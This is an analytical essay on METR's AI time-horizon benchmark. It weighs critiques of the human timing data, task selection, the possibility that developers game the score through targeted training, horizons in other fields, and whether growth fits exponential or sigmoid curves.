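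Witkin objects most sharply to how METR paid the people it timed. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took on it, and the fastest person received a further bonus of their full rate multiplied by that average. At $100 an hour, on a task that took four hours on average, success earned an extra $200 and being fastest another $400. Most people had little chance of being fastest, so Witkin argues that they could earn more by working slowly. He calls it bizarre to pay people by the hour when the aim is to measure how long they take.

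That argument is weaker if people had other tasks to go to. An hour on the next task earned the same wage plus another chance at a success bonus, so people gained by working slowly only if they were about to run out of tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that the scheme instead encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The scheme may therefore have lengthened some successful attempts while removing other slow ones from the average, and nobody has measured the net effect.

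### Newcomers and maintainers

The people METR timed also lacked experience with the particular code and tools. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port.

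METR also compared its contractors with maintainers, the staff who look after a body of code and know it well. It took five recent issues from one of its own internal projects, split one of them in two, and timed both groups on four of the resulting six:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| Second half of the split issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
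| Add comments to ten Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 |

On the last issue, the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it, so the true ratio is probably higher.

Witkin concludes from this that METR's human times, and therefore its time horizons, are almost certainly inflated. He argues that if a task takes METR's contractors five hours but would take an engineer with the right background only one, a five-hour horizon misleads people about how much engineering labour the model can replace.

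Kwa and colleagues conclude instead that the horizon corresponds better to the work of a capable newcomer than to that of an experienced insider. The models' results on the six issues were consistent with the contractors' times and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The models failed in all of about 30 attempts to add the comments, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but less surprising for a 90-minute one. METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little background knowledge, whereas these issues came from everyday work, so the ratios can't simply be applied to the benchmark. But Witkin's warning does apply to anyone who reads "human time" as the time of an employee who already knows the job.

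### Errors that shift the trend and errors that tilt it

Defenders of the chart often argue that errors in the human times don't matter much if they affect all tasks equally. Suppose METR measures the horizons in the second column below for models released seven months apart. The other two columns show the true horizons under two different errors.

| Months since the first model | Measured horizon | True horizon if every human time is five times too long | True horizon if the error grows with task length |
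|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 7 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 14 | 60 minutes | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 21 | 120 minutes | 24 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 28 | 240 minutes | 48 minutes | 60 minutes |

In the third column, every horizon is a fifth of its measured value but still doubles every seven months. This delays each milestone by 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months. Even if every human completion time were 18 times too long, the delay would be less than two and a half years.

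In the last column, the human times are correct for 15-minute tasks, too long by a factor of two for one-hour tasks, and too long by a factor of four for four-hour tasks. The true horizon therefore doubles every 14 months. Growth is still exponential, but at half the measured speed, and the gap between the measured and true horizons keeps widening.

Witkin argues that METR's errors are of this second kind. Someone with the right speciality can't do a very short task much faster, but might do a long one much faster. Better human times would then narrow the gap between long and short tasks and lengthen the doubling time. He also argues that METR's confidence intervals don't account for these errors, because METR treated the human times as fixed when calculating them.

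METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication, but Kwa's note for METR in the same month addresses many of the same points. He concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. But he argues that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length wouldn't change the doubling time much. The arithmetic supports this if the error builds up evenly, from nothing on the shortest tasks to, say, a factor of ten on the longest. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, and correcting for the error leaves 10, so a doubling time of seven months becomes just over nine.

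Errors in human completion times could distort the recent trend more if they are concentrated in the longest tasks. Going from one hour to 16 hours takes only four doublings, and an error that grows by a factor of four over that range would remove two of them. Kwa relays a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks lack measured human times.

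There is a little evidence about which way such an error might run. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. Its human times were estimates for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four issues rated at under 15 minutes, whereas the estimates implied about 4. On two issues rated at one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes against an implied 120.

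The estimates were about an eighth of the contractors' times on the easy issues but nearly the same on the harder ones. This made the weaker models' horizons too short by METR's standard and the trend steeper. On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Familiarity with the code shortened the short tasks most here, the opposite of what Witkin conjectured. The maintainers' results look similar, with ratios of 14 to 19 on the five-minute issues and about 6 on the 20-minute one. These are only ten tasks, and none took anyone a full day, so they don't rule out Witkin's effect on longer work.

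Witkin is right that METR's published confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, though Kwa and colleagues separately tested multiplying each time by a random error and found little effect on the forecast. In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* included the uncertainty in the human times throughout the calculation. The intervals around the horizons became 14 percent wider, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Errors on individual tasks can be large, but independent errors partly cancel out over many tasks.

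The horizons themselves were less robust. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might change the doubling time. If so, the times for hard tasks would be too short relative to the others, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

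Witkin goes much further, arguing that these problems mean nobody should change their views at all because of the graph. He held to this in the comments under his article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, when a reader asked him to predict how a differently paid sample would perform so that someone could test it, though he said he would consider making a prediction. He accepts that the graph is decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering, which he says hardly anyone doubted, but thinks it is too noisy to show how fast. His criticisms suggest that the horizons in hours could be off by a factor of two or more, but they don't justify rejecting the growth rate, which has held up against the errors people have been able to test.

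### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Even with perfectly accurate human times, METR's formula would still assume that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

Their starting point was METR's formula, rewritten with the logarithm of the odds of success:

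log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The number α represents the AI system's ability, and β again determines how sharply success falls as the human time t grows. METR's original method gives each system its own β. Nguyen and Fithian used one β for all systems, a variant that METR had already tried and found more accurate.

In their first model, they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

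The curve f is a spline, a smooth curve built from short polynomial pieces joined end to end. It can be steep over one range of task lengths and flat over another, but it can never fall, so a longer task can't count as easier on average. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each AI system, and they predicted no better than the simpler formula. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single spline to all 26 systems, which gave them far more data for each bend in the curve.

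Their second model returns to standard item response theory, which METR had simplified, and estimates each task's difficulty partly from which AI systems solve it. The curve f converts human time into an expected difficulty, but a task can be easier or harder than others of the same length, and tasks from the same family can deviate together. Human time can therefore be compared with how difficult the tasks were for the AI systems.

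Over most of the scale, a task's difficulty for AI systems rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the curve is nearly flat, so a task that takes people half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes a few minutes.

This means that the same proportional increase in horizon can require very different gains in ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of human time normally adds 1 unit of difficulty but adds only 0.2 units in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 2 minutes to 30 takes just under four doublings, so an AI system needs only about 0.8 units more ability. Going from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours also multiplies the horizon by 15 but requires about 3.9 units. Nguyen and Fithian similarly describe a jump from 3 minutes to 30 as much easier than one from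 30 minutes to 5 hours.

They don't establish why the stretch is flat. One possible cause is the time people spent on instructions. If a 10-minute task takes longer than a 5-minute one mainly because its instructions are longer, the extra time is weak evidence that the work is harder.

A flexible curve can fit noise, so Nguyen and Fithian checked their models by cross-validation, which tests a model's predictions on data not used to fit it. They divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been the test group once. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. One score is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so an 80 percent forecast of success scores 0.04 if the AI succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Both their models beat the straight-line version on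 all 12 scores.

Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizons for these systems fall outside METR's 95 percent confidence intervals. For most individual systems, though, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the evidence for it comes from pooling them. The new and old curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch hardly affects the horizons that attract attention today.

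Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability α without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight line doesn't follow the local bend, so its horizons track ability well even where the conversion into minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian say that if the true curve is bent, METR's numbers are still valuable as measures of ability but shouldn't be called time horizons.

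Nguyen and Fithian advise reading horizons alongside two other charts. One plots the estimated difficulty of every task against its human time and shows where the relationship flattens. The other shows how the chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, such as 4 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour, changes from one AI system to the next. Where the lines for two lengths run close together, the difference in human time is a poor guide to what the systems can do. The charts can't be used to check whether the tasks are realistic or the human times accurate, and Nguyen and Fithian assume both.

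Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, since their models never use release dates and the growth appears only when the results are plotted against time. Before their paper appeared, a METR employee, speaking personally, had defended the trend on similar grounds in the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*. The employee wrote that many curves relating success to task length would still produce exponential growth in the horizon, and posted a deliberately crude one to show this. That argument covers METR's existing tasks, which take people up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again on longer tasks. If it flattened, horizons could leap from days to weeks with only a small gain in ability, and if it steepened, they could stall while AI systems kept improving at the same rate.

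## Which tasks are in the test

A test can show steady growth in an ability that has little bearing on anything else. Epoch AI cites an example from the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who applied the idea of a time horizon to chess. By that standard, chess programs already had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, and modern ones have horizons of decades. Converting chess ratings into hours is speculative, as Epoch AI admits, but chess programs did improve for decades. Their improvement did not extend beyond chess, even though some researchers had considered chess a good proxy for general intelligence.

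METR's tasks are far more varied than chess games, but METR says they are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI companies have put a great deal of effort into these same fields.

### Few tasks decide a score

METR's first suite had 170 tasks, but most of them hardly affect the horizon of a leading model. The 66 shortest take people a few seconds, and the best models had solved nearly all of them by early 2025. Leading models differ in their results on tasks near the limit of their ability, which moved from about one hour to more than four during 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, six of which take more than two hours.

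Solving one more of the 14 tasks between one and four hours long would raise a model's horizon by roughly 10 percent. This estimate assumes that a model solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, and that task lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Going from one hour to four takes two doublings, so there are seven tasks per doubling, and each additional task multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/7). If the horizon doubles every seven months, one task is equivalent to about a month of progress.

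The estimate is about right, although real models don't divide tasks so neatly. A commenter on the post noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75 percent on the suite and GPT-5 about 70 percent, while Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice as long. If every task counts equally, that five-point gap is eight or nine tasks.

A cluster of failures can affect a model's measured horizon as much as a few extra successes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours long, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The post attributes this to the model failing all six tasks between two and four hours long. Most of them were capture-the-flag contests, cybersecurity exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. Those failures pulled METR's logistic curve down at shorter lengths too. The post suggests, without direct evidence, that Anthropic may have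 avoided training the model in skills that hackers could misuse.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. It drew the additional long tasks from HCAST problems that were not in the original paper but later passed its quality checks. The leading models had also improved by then. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours, the length METR gave as the minimum horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview. With so few long tasks, the error bars are also very wide. The November 2026 suite adds tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

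### How a developer could raise its score

*How to game the METR plot* bases its argument on these small numbers and on the fact that the topics are public. An appendix to the paper that introduced HCAST describes the tasks in order of length. Most of those between an hour and a half and three and a half hours are capture-the-flag contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer who wanted a longer horizon could generate similar problems for training, or buy them from data suppliers such as Scale, Mercor and Surge. One or two extra successes would then raise the horizon noticeably.

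The author argues that METR's results are unlikely to generalize because METR measures exactly the capabilities that the companies are working on. The author does not accuse any company of targeting these capabilities to look good on METR's chart. OpenAI had said openly that it was targeting them in its Codex coding models, and it had other reasons to want them.

By the rough calculation above, a developer who gained five of the 14 tasks through such training would lengthen its model's horizon by about 64 percent and appear five months ahead of the trend. That could easily reverse the order of two competing models, but it would matter much less to a six-year trend in which horizons grew from seconds to hours. The whole trend would be too steep only if developers gained more tasks this way with each generation of models, and longer ones each time. This could happen if they kept increasing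 their spending on such training.

The post also claims that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's method. Its author obtained much the same trend by reconstructing the horizons from each model's overall success rate, without using the results on individual tasks. The METR employee who had argued that many other curves would give the same trend attributed it to the roughly even spread of METR's task lengths on a logarithmic scale and the roughly steady rise in the models' overall scores.

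The second fact could have turned out otherwise. In the same discussion, a participant who had come to accept that the choice of curve didn't matter asked what would have broken the trend, and guessed several months without progress. The trend is therefore an empirical finding of steady progress, but only on one particular collection of tasks. Another reply called the match between the test's topics and the companies' priorities the riskier confounder. A co-author of METR's original paper disagreed with parts of the post, but he put the limited number and distribution of tasks near the top of his list of reasons why people overrate time horizons.

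The post's author also suspected that the link between task length and success depends on the tasks that take people only seconds. A commenter removed those tasks and refitted the line. The slope barely changed, but the share of the variation in success that task length explained fell from 83 percent to 51 percent. A METR researcher replied that any narrower range of lengths would have this effect. If every task took 47 minutes, length could explain none of the differences in success between them, however well it predicted success over a wider range.

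METR also found that the growth rate for 2023 to 2025, measured without the short tasks, was within 11 percent of the rate for 2019 to 2025, so the short tasks did not create the trend. But for tasks longer than a minute, factors other than length account for about half of the variation in success, so a task's topic could matter a lot.

### Leaked answers, targeted training and a focus on coding

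The claim that companies are "training on the test" can mean several things, the most damaging being that the answers leaked. A model trained on a solution may succeed by recalling it, and its score then doesn't accurately measure even its programming ability. Some of METR's problems are public, and METR can't be certain that the private ones haven't leaked. Leaks could also make the trend steeper, because later models train on more recent data, which may contain more of the leaked material. Testing old and new models on fresh, unpublished problems would show how much of the growth is due to leaks. The gaming post doesn't establish that answers leaked, since a public description of a task's topic doesn't reveal its solution.

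Training aimed at the test's topics gives a model a real skill. For example, a model trained on thousands of capture-the-flag contests can solve new ones. Its horizon is accurate for contests of that kind but too long for software work in general. Software tasks of the same length would reveal this overestimate if they covered topics the developer had no reason to expect, but new contests wouldn't.

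If a company wants its models to be good at coding and succeeds, the chart is right about coding and nobody has gamed anything. But a reader who takes the trend for the progress of AI in general is mistaken. Correcting that mistake requires testing other kinds of work, because even new or obscure software tasks only measure ability at software.

Most of the post's evidence, especially OpenAI's stated aims for Codex, concerns this honest focus on coding. The post shows that targeted training would be easy, but not that it accounts for much of any model's horizon.

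### Horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR compared nine existing benchmarks to find out whether other fields show similar growth. It ran almost no new experiments. Most of the benchmarks published only one overall percentage for each AI model, which isn't enough to fit a curve. In those cases METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own tasks, where each doubling of length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. It then looked for the horizon that would produce the published percentage.

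For example, people took a median of 112 seconds on OSWorld, the set of simple computer tasks. METR divides this by their success rate, about 72 percent, to allow for failures, which gives 155 seconds. In spring 2025 the best system scored 42.5 percent, according to Epoch AI, so its odds of success were about 0.74. If every task is treated as 155 seconds long, the tasks would have to be about 30 percent shorter for the odds to be even. The horizon is therefore just under two minutes.

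The same formula would convert a score of 85 percent to a horizon of 19 minutes, far longer than the typical task in the benchmark. That figure would depend almost entirely on the assumed slope. METR warns that many of its horizons are extrapolations like this, beyond the range of task lengths in the benchmark.

In programming, science questions and mathematics contests, METR found horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were far shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. Poor tools may explain part of that gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, traced 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. However, models also did badly on WebArena, another computer-use benchmark, which gave them web pages as text. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

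AI capability can grow exponentially in every domain but at rates different enough to lead to very different outcomes. The horizon in mathematics contests doubled about every three months, and the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. If both rates continued for five years, the mathematics horizon would double 20 times and grow about a millionfold, while the driving horizon would double three times and grow eightfold.

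METR could not calculate a meaningful horizon for video understanding. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, the model would fall to 50 percent only on videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR wondered whether length mattered so little because much of each long video was irrelevant to the question. To check, it ran a smaller model on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. It again found little or no relation between length and success, perhaps because a question about a long video needs no more steps than a question about a short one.

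METR's main analysis left out benchmarks where task length had too little effect on whether models succeeded. This is sensible, because a time horizon has no clear meaning on such benchmarks. But it means the finding of exponential growth in every field applies only to fields where the method works.

The tested tasks are also a small part of the economy. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that are mostly absent from the nine benchmarks. Epoch AI cites an estimate that only about 35 percent of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software accounts for an even smaller share.

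### Whether agreement between benchmarks is evidence

In a comment on Witkin's article in Transformer, a reader drew a simple inference from METR's comparison, that if many benchmarks show exponential growth, the growth must be general. As the reader remembered it, Marcus had predicted that the trend would not extend beyond software, and the comparison suggested that he was wrong.

Witkin replied that the other benchmarks have many of the same flaws as METR's and sometimes worse ones. People guessed how long many of the tasks take humans instead of measuring it, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and the leading companies aggressively fine-tune their models for all of these tests. He concluded that because so many of the errors are correlated, the other benchmarks can't show that METR's trend is robust.

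He is right about the guesses. For the AIME, a mathematics contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It then adjusted each question's time for the chance that a strong contestant, roughly among the top 250 in the United States, would solve it, which it put at 98 percent for the first question and 10 percent for the last. For another set of mathematics problems, Kwa timed himself.

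But guesses made by different people in different ways would probably err in different directions, so they explain why the horizons vary so much between fields more easily than why nearly all of them rise quickly. Training is a more likely common cause. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Benchmark designers also like such answers. METR expects benchmarks to be easier for AI models than real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks cost little to run and score and so suit this kind of training. It adds that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon.

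This matters because two explanations predict the same results. On one, AI capability is growing exponentially across intellectual work in general. On the other, it is growing that way only where developers can train against an automatic score. Bayes' theorem says how a result should change the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(result if growth is general) / P(result if growth needs automatic scoring)

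A steep rise on a programming benchmark is about equally likely under both explanations, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The same holds for a mathematics contest or a set of multiple-choice science questions. Someone who starts at even odds will still be near even odds after seeing steep rises on nine such benchmarks.

Witkin's reply therefore rebuts the inference that growth is general, but it gives much weaker support to his view that the evidence should change nobody's mind about the rate of progress. Even if growth depends on automatic scoring, the nine benchmarks suggest that AI models are improving very fast on a much wider range of tasks than METR's suite covers, which a reader could reasonably have doubted in 2025.

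The self-driving data are the only series in the comparison that doesn't come from a benchmark, and they show the slowest growth. That is what one would expect if benchmarks favour the fields where progress is fastest, but it is weak evidence, because self-driving is a single case and one where a mistake can kill someone.

### What independent evidence would look like

*WeirdML Time Horizons* provides a partly independent check on METR's trend. It covers 17 unusual machine-learning problems that METR did not write, and it estimates human times differently. The estimated 50% horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months, which is close to METR's trend.

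The benchmark's author got the estimates by asking four language models how long a typical AI researcher would need for each problem. Their answers sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author made his own estimates for three of the problems, and these were three to eight times lower. Correcting all the times to match his estimates shortened the horizons by the same factor but lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months.

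WeirdML is a useful check on whether METR's tasks or timings produced the trend. It can't show that the trend extends beyond machine learning problems that a computer can score, because it contains only those. METR also supports the benchmark, though this probably matters less than the subject the two tests share.

The author also fitted separate curves for reaching low and high scores on the problems. GPT-5's horizon was shorter for the high scores, although tasks that take people the same time should be about equally hard. He suggests that people may spend the same number of hours writing a lot of routine code or searching for one clever idea, and that AI has a much greater advantage at the routine code. Two test designers could therefore choose machine-learning tasks of identical lengths and still get different horizons.

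Records of everyday work avoid some of these problems, because nobody selected the tasks for a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working on the company's own research succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. With nine monitoring tasks for every coding task of this kind, the combined success rate would be 74 percent, and with the proportions reversed it would be 30 percent. A trend in such data is therefore informative only if the mix of tasks stays the same or the analysis corrects for changes in it. OpenAI also reported these figures itself, and they cover a field in which it has a strong incentive to improve its models.

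A sample of ordinary tasks from several occupations, including some where success is hard to check, would give better evidence on generality. People would have to do the same tasks under timed conditions, and experts with no stake in the result would judge the work without knowing who had done it. The sample would also have to stay private while several generations of models attempted it.

The most informative fields would be those that AI companies had not yet trained for. If horizons there doubled as fast as they do in software, the case for general growth would be much stronger. If they stayed flat until companies started buying training data for those fields and then rose sharply, the growth would still be real, but forecasting it would require knowing which kinds of work companies could train for next.

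## Whether the curve is exponential

The straight line on METR's chart describes past growth, but several curves can fit the same data and give very different forecasts. Two serious alternatives to the exponential are a sigmoid, which begins like an exponential and later levels off, and a faster-than-exponential curve, which also begins like one but has a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

### Three curves with the same beginning

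If d is the number of months since some starting point, the formulas for the horizon h are:

exponential: h = h₀ × 2^(d/T)

sigmoid: h = H/(1 + e^(−k(d − m)))

faster than exponential: h = h₀ × (1 − d/D)^(−p)

In the exponential, h₀ is the horizon at the start and T is the doubling time, which never changes.

In the sigmoid, H is the ceiling, k determines how fast the curve rises, and m is the date of the inflection point. Long before m, the curve is nearly exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/k. The number of minutes the horizon gains each month increases until m, when the horizon reaches half the ceiling, and decreases afterwards.

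In the last formula, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, and p determines the percentage. If the first doubling takes 8 months and each later one takes 8 percent less, infinitely many doublings fit into 8/0.08, or 100 months. D is the date when those 100 months end, and the formula has to break down before then.

With invented numbers, the three curves look like this:

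| Months since the first model | Sigmoid with a ceiling of 33 hours | Exponential, doubling every 7 months | Each doubling 8% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 14 | 59 minutes | 60 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 28 | 217 minutes | 240 minutes | 246 minutes |
| 42 | 11 hours | 16 hours | 25 hours |
| 56 | 22 hours | 64 hours | 245 hours |
| 70 | 30 hours | 256 hours | 5,900 hours |

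For more than two years, the curves stay within 14 percent of each other, a gap far smaller than the usual uncertainty in a single horizon estimate. By month 70, they range from less than a working week to about three working years.

The ceiling of a sigmoid is especially hard to estimate from early data. If the ceiling in the table were ten times higher, the horizon at month 28 would be 237 minutes instead of 217. METR doesn't fit sigmoids partly because small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. It also calls a sigmoid a poor fit because it has seen no slowdown. That goes slightly too far. A sigmoid with a distant enough ceiling would look the same as an exponential so far, so the data can rule out only a ceiling close to today's horizons.

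METR also fitted a straight line in minutes and a hyperbolic curve, which grows faster than an exponential, to data from models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than either.

### A sigmoid that had already turned

The most direct challenge to the exponential is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 preprint by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. They fitted a sigmoid to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released by OpenAI in November 2025). Their fit put the curve's inflection point on 6 June 2025, whereas METR's original paper had put it far in the future. The sigmoid typically missed a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

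Ge and colleagues call continued exponential improvement plausible and say that the data alone can't rule out either curve. They say their work shows how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

Ge and colleagues also concede that their comparison of the two curves isn't fair. METR fitted its line by minimizing the squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimizing the squared error in the horizon itself, and scored both curves by that measure. Their sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while METR's exponential has two. They don't report a simple exponential fitted the same way as the sigmoid, so their results don't show how much of the sigmoid's better fit comes from its shape.

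### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

The choice between horizons and their logarithms may seem technical, but it determines which models the curve has to match. Suppose a curve is 20 percent too low for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

| Model | METR's horizon | Error in minutes | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
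| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 35 | 1,200 | 0.10 |

Suppose a curve misses the time horizons of an early model and a newer one by the same factor, and the newer model's horizon is a thousand times longer. If the curve is fitted on a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally. If it is fitted in minutes, the newer model's error counts a thousand times as much, so the best-fitting curve follows the last few models closely and can miss the early ones by almost any factor.

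A rough reconstruction uses a sigmoid with its inflection on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 200 minutes, fitted to match the measured horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This curve puts GPT-4's horizon at about 6 seconds, while METR measured 5.4 minutes, about fifty times as long. If error is scored in squared minutes, this miss counts against the curve no more than a miss of five and a half minutes on GPT-5.

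Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in each time horizon is roughly proportional to its length. METR's intervals extend about a factor of two on either side for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Fitting the horizons in minutes assumes the newer one is known as precisely as the older one, to within a few minutes. Someone who cares mainly about the near future has a reason to give recent models more weight, but can do that by fitting only those models on a logarithmic scale. METR did this and found faster growth.

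Whether a sigmoid has an inflection point depends on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. Its percentage growth rate is k(1 − h/H), which falls from the beginning and has halved by the inflection point on a linear axis. On METR's logarithmic axis, the curve therefore flattens throughout and has no inflection point. If Ge and colleagues' sigmoid were right, percentage growth at its inflection point in June 2025 would have been half as fast as in the early years. But METR's doubling times are shorter for recent models than for the whole period, which implies that percentage growth has sped up.

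Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or has hit a wall, one needs a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. No such scale exists for AI capability. His argument counts against any claim about the true shape of capability growth, including claims that it is slowing. One can still tell whether a time horizon has stopped rising, because a horizon that is flat in minutes is also flat in logarithms, or in any other unit that increases with it.

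### The implied ceiling

Ge and colleagues' sigmoid implies a definite prediction of this kind. They don't state its ceiling, but a sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On METR's first suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. A straight line between them passes through 103 minutes on 6 June, the date of the inflection point. The curve's typical error is 5 minutes, so its ceiling must be near 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

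The fit leaves out Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same first suite. The sigmoid can't rise above 200 minutes, so it misses this model by at least 89 minutes. Measuring error in squared minutes made the sigmoid look precise on the 15 models in the fit, but the square of this one error is about 19 times the total squared error for all 15.

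Claude Opus 4.5 alone didn't refute the ceiling, because its interval began below two hours, but later models did. Those models were tested on METR's enlarged suite, which tends to give strong models longer horizons. METR reports that GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent on the new suite, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at a little over five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, with an interval that began at about five, and in May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over three times the adjusted ceiling.

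This sigmoid therefore failed within three months of publication. A sigmoid with a ceiling of several weeks or months would still fit the data, and no later measurement contradicts it.

### One curve for the base model and another for reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for a slowdown, which is more interesting than the simple sigmoid. AI companies first train a base model on a vast amount of text. Since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, they have also trained models to reason step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues suggest that the base models drove the early growth and then levelled off, and that reasoning kept the total rising. Their formula multiplies the two:

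h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here b is a sigmoid for the base models and r is a sigmoid for reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Fitted to METR's task results, the base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

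The multiplication matters because it lets several technologies that each level off look like one exponential. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with k technologies that mature one after another at even intervals:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and α is the interval, which must be at least 2. When quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates add. Before any of the technologies matures, each grows at a rate of about 1, so the product of k technologies grows at a rate of about k. With three technologies, the rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 as they mature, and growth stops after the last one does. Exponential growth can continue only if new technologies arrive to replace the old ones. Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade but see no guarantee of more.

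The fit gives their explanation little support. The typical error is 14 minutes when both parts are sigmoids, 54 when both are exponentials, and 23 when both are splines. Splines are flexible enough that they should fit the data about as closely as sigmoids. They score worse here partly because the curves were fitted to predict success on tasks, while the score measures errors in minutes. The reasoning curve's inflection point was also still four months away when the preprint appeared, so its ceiling was the unstable kind that METR warns about.

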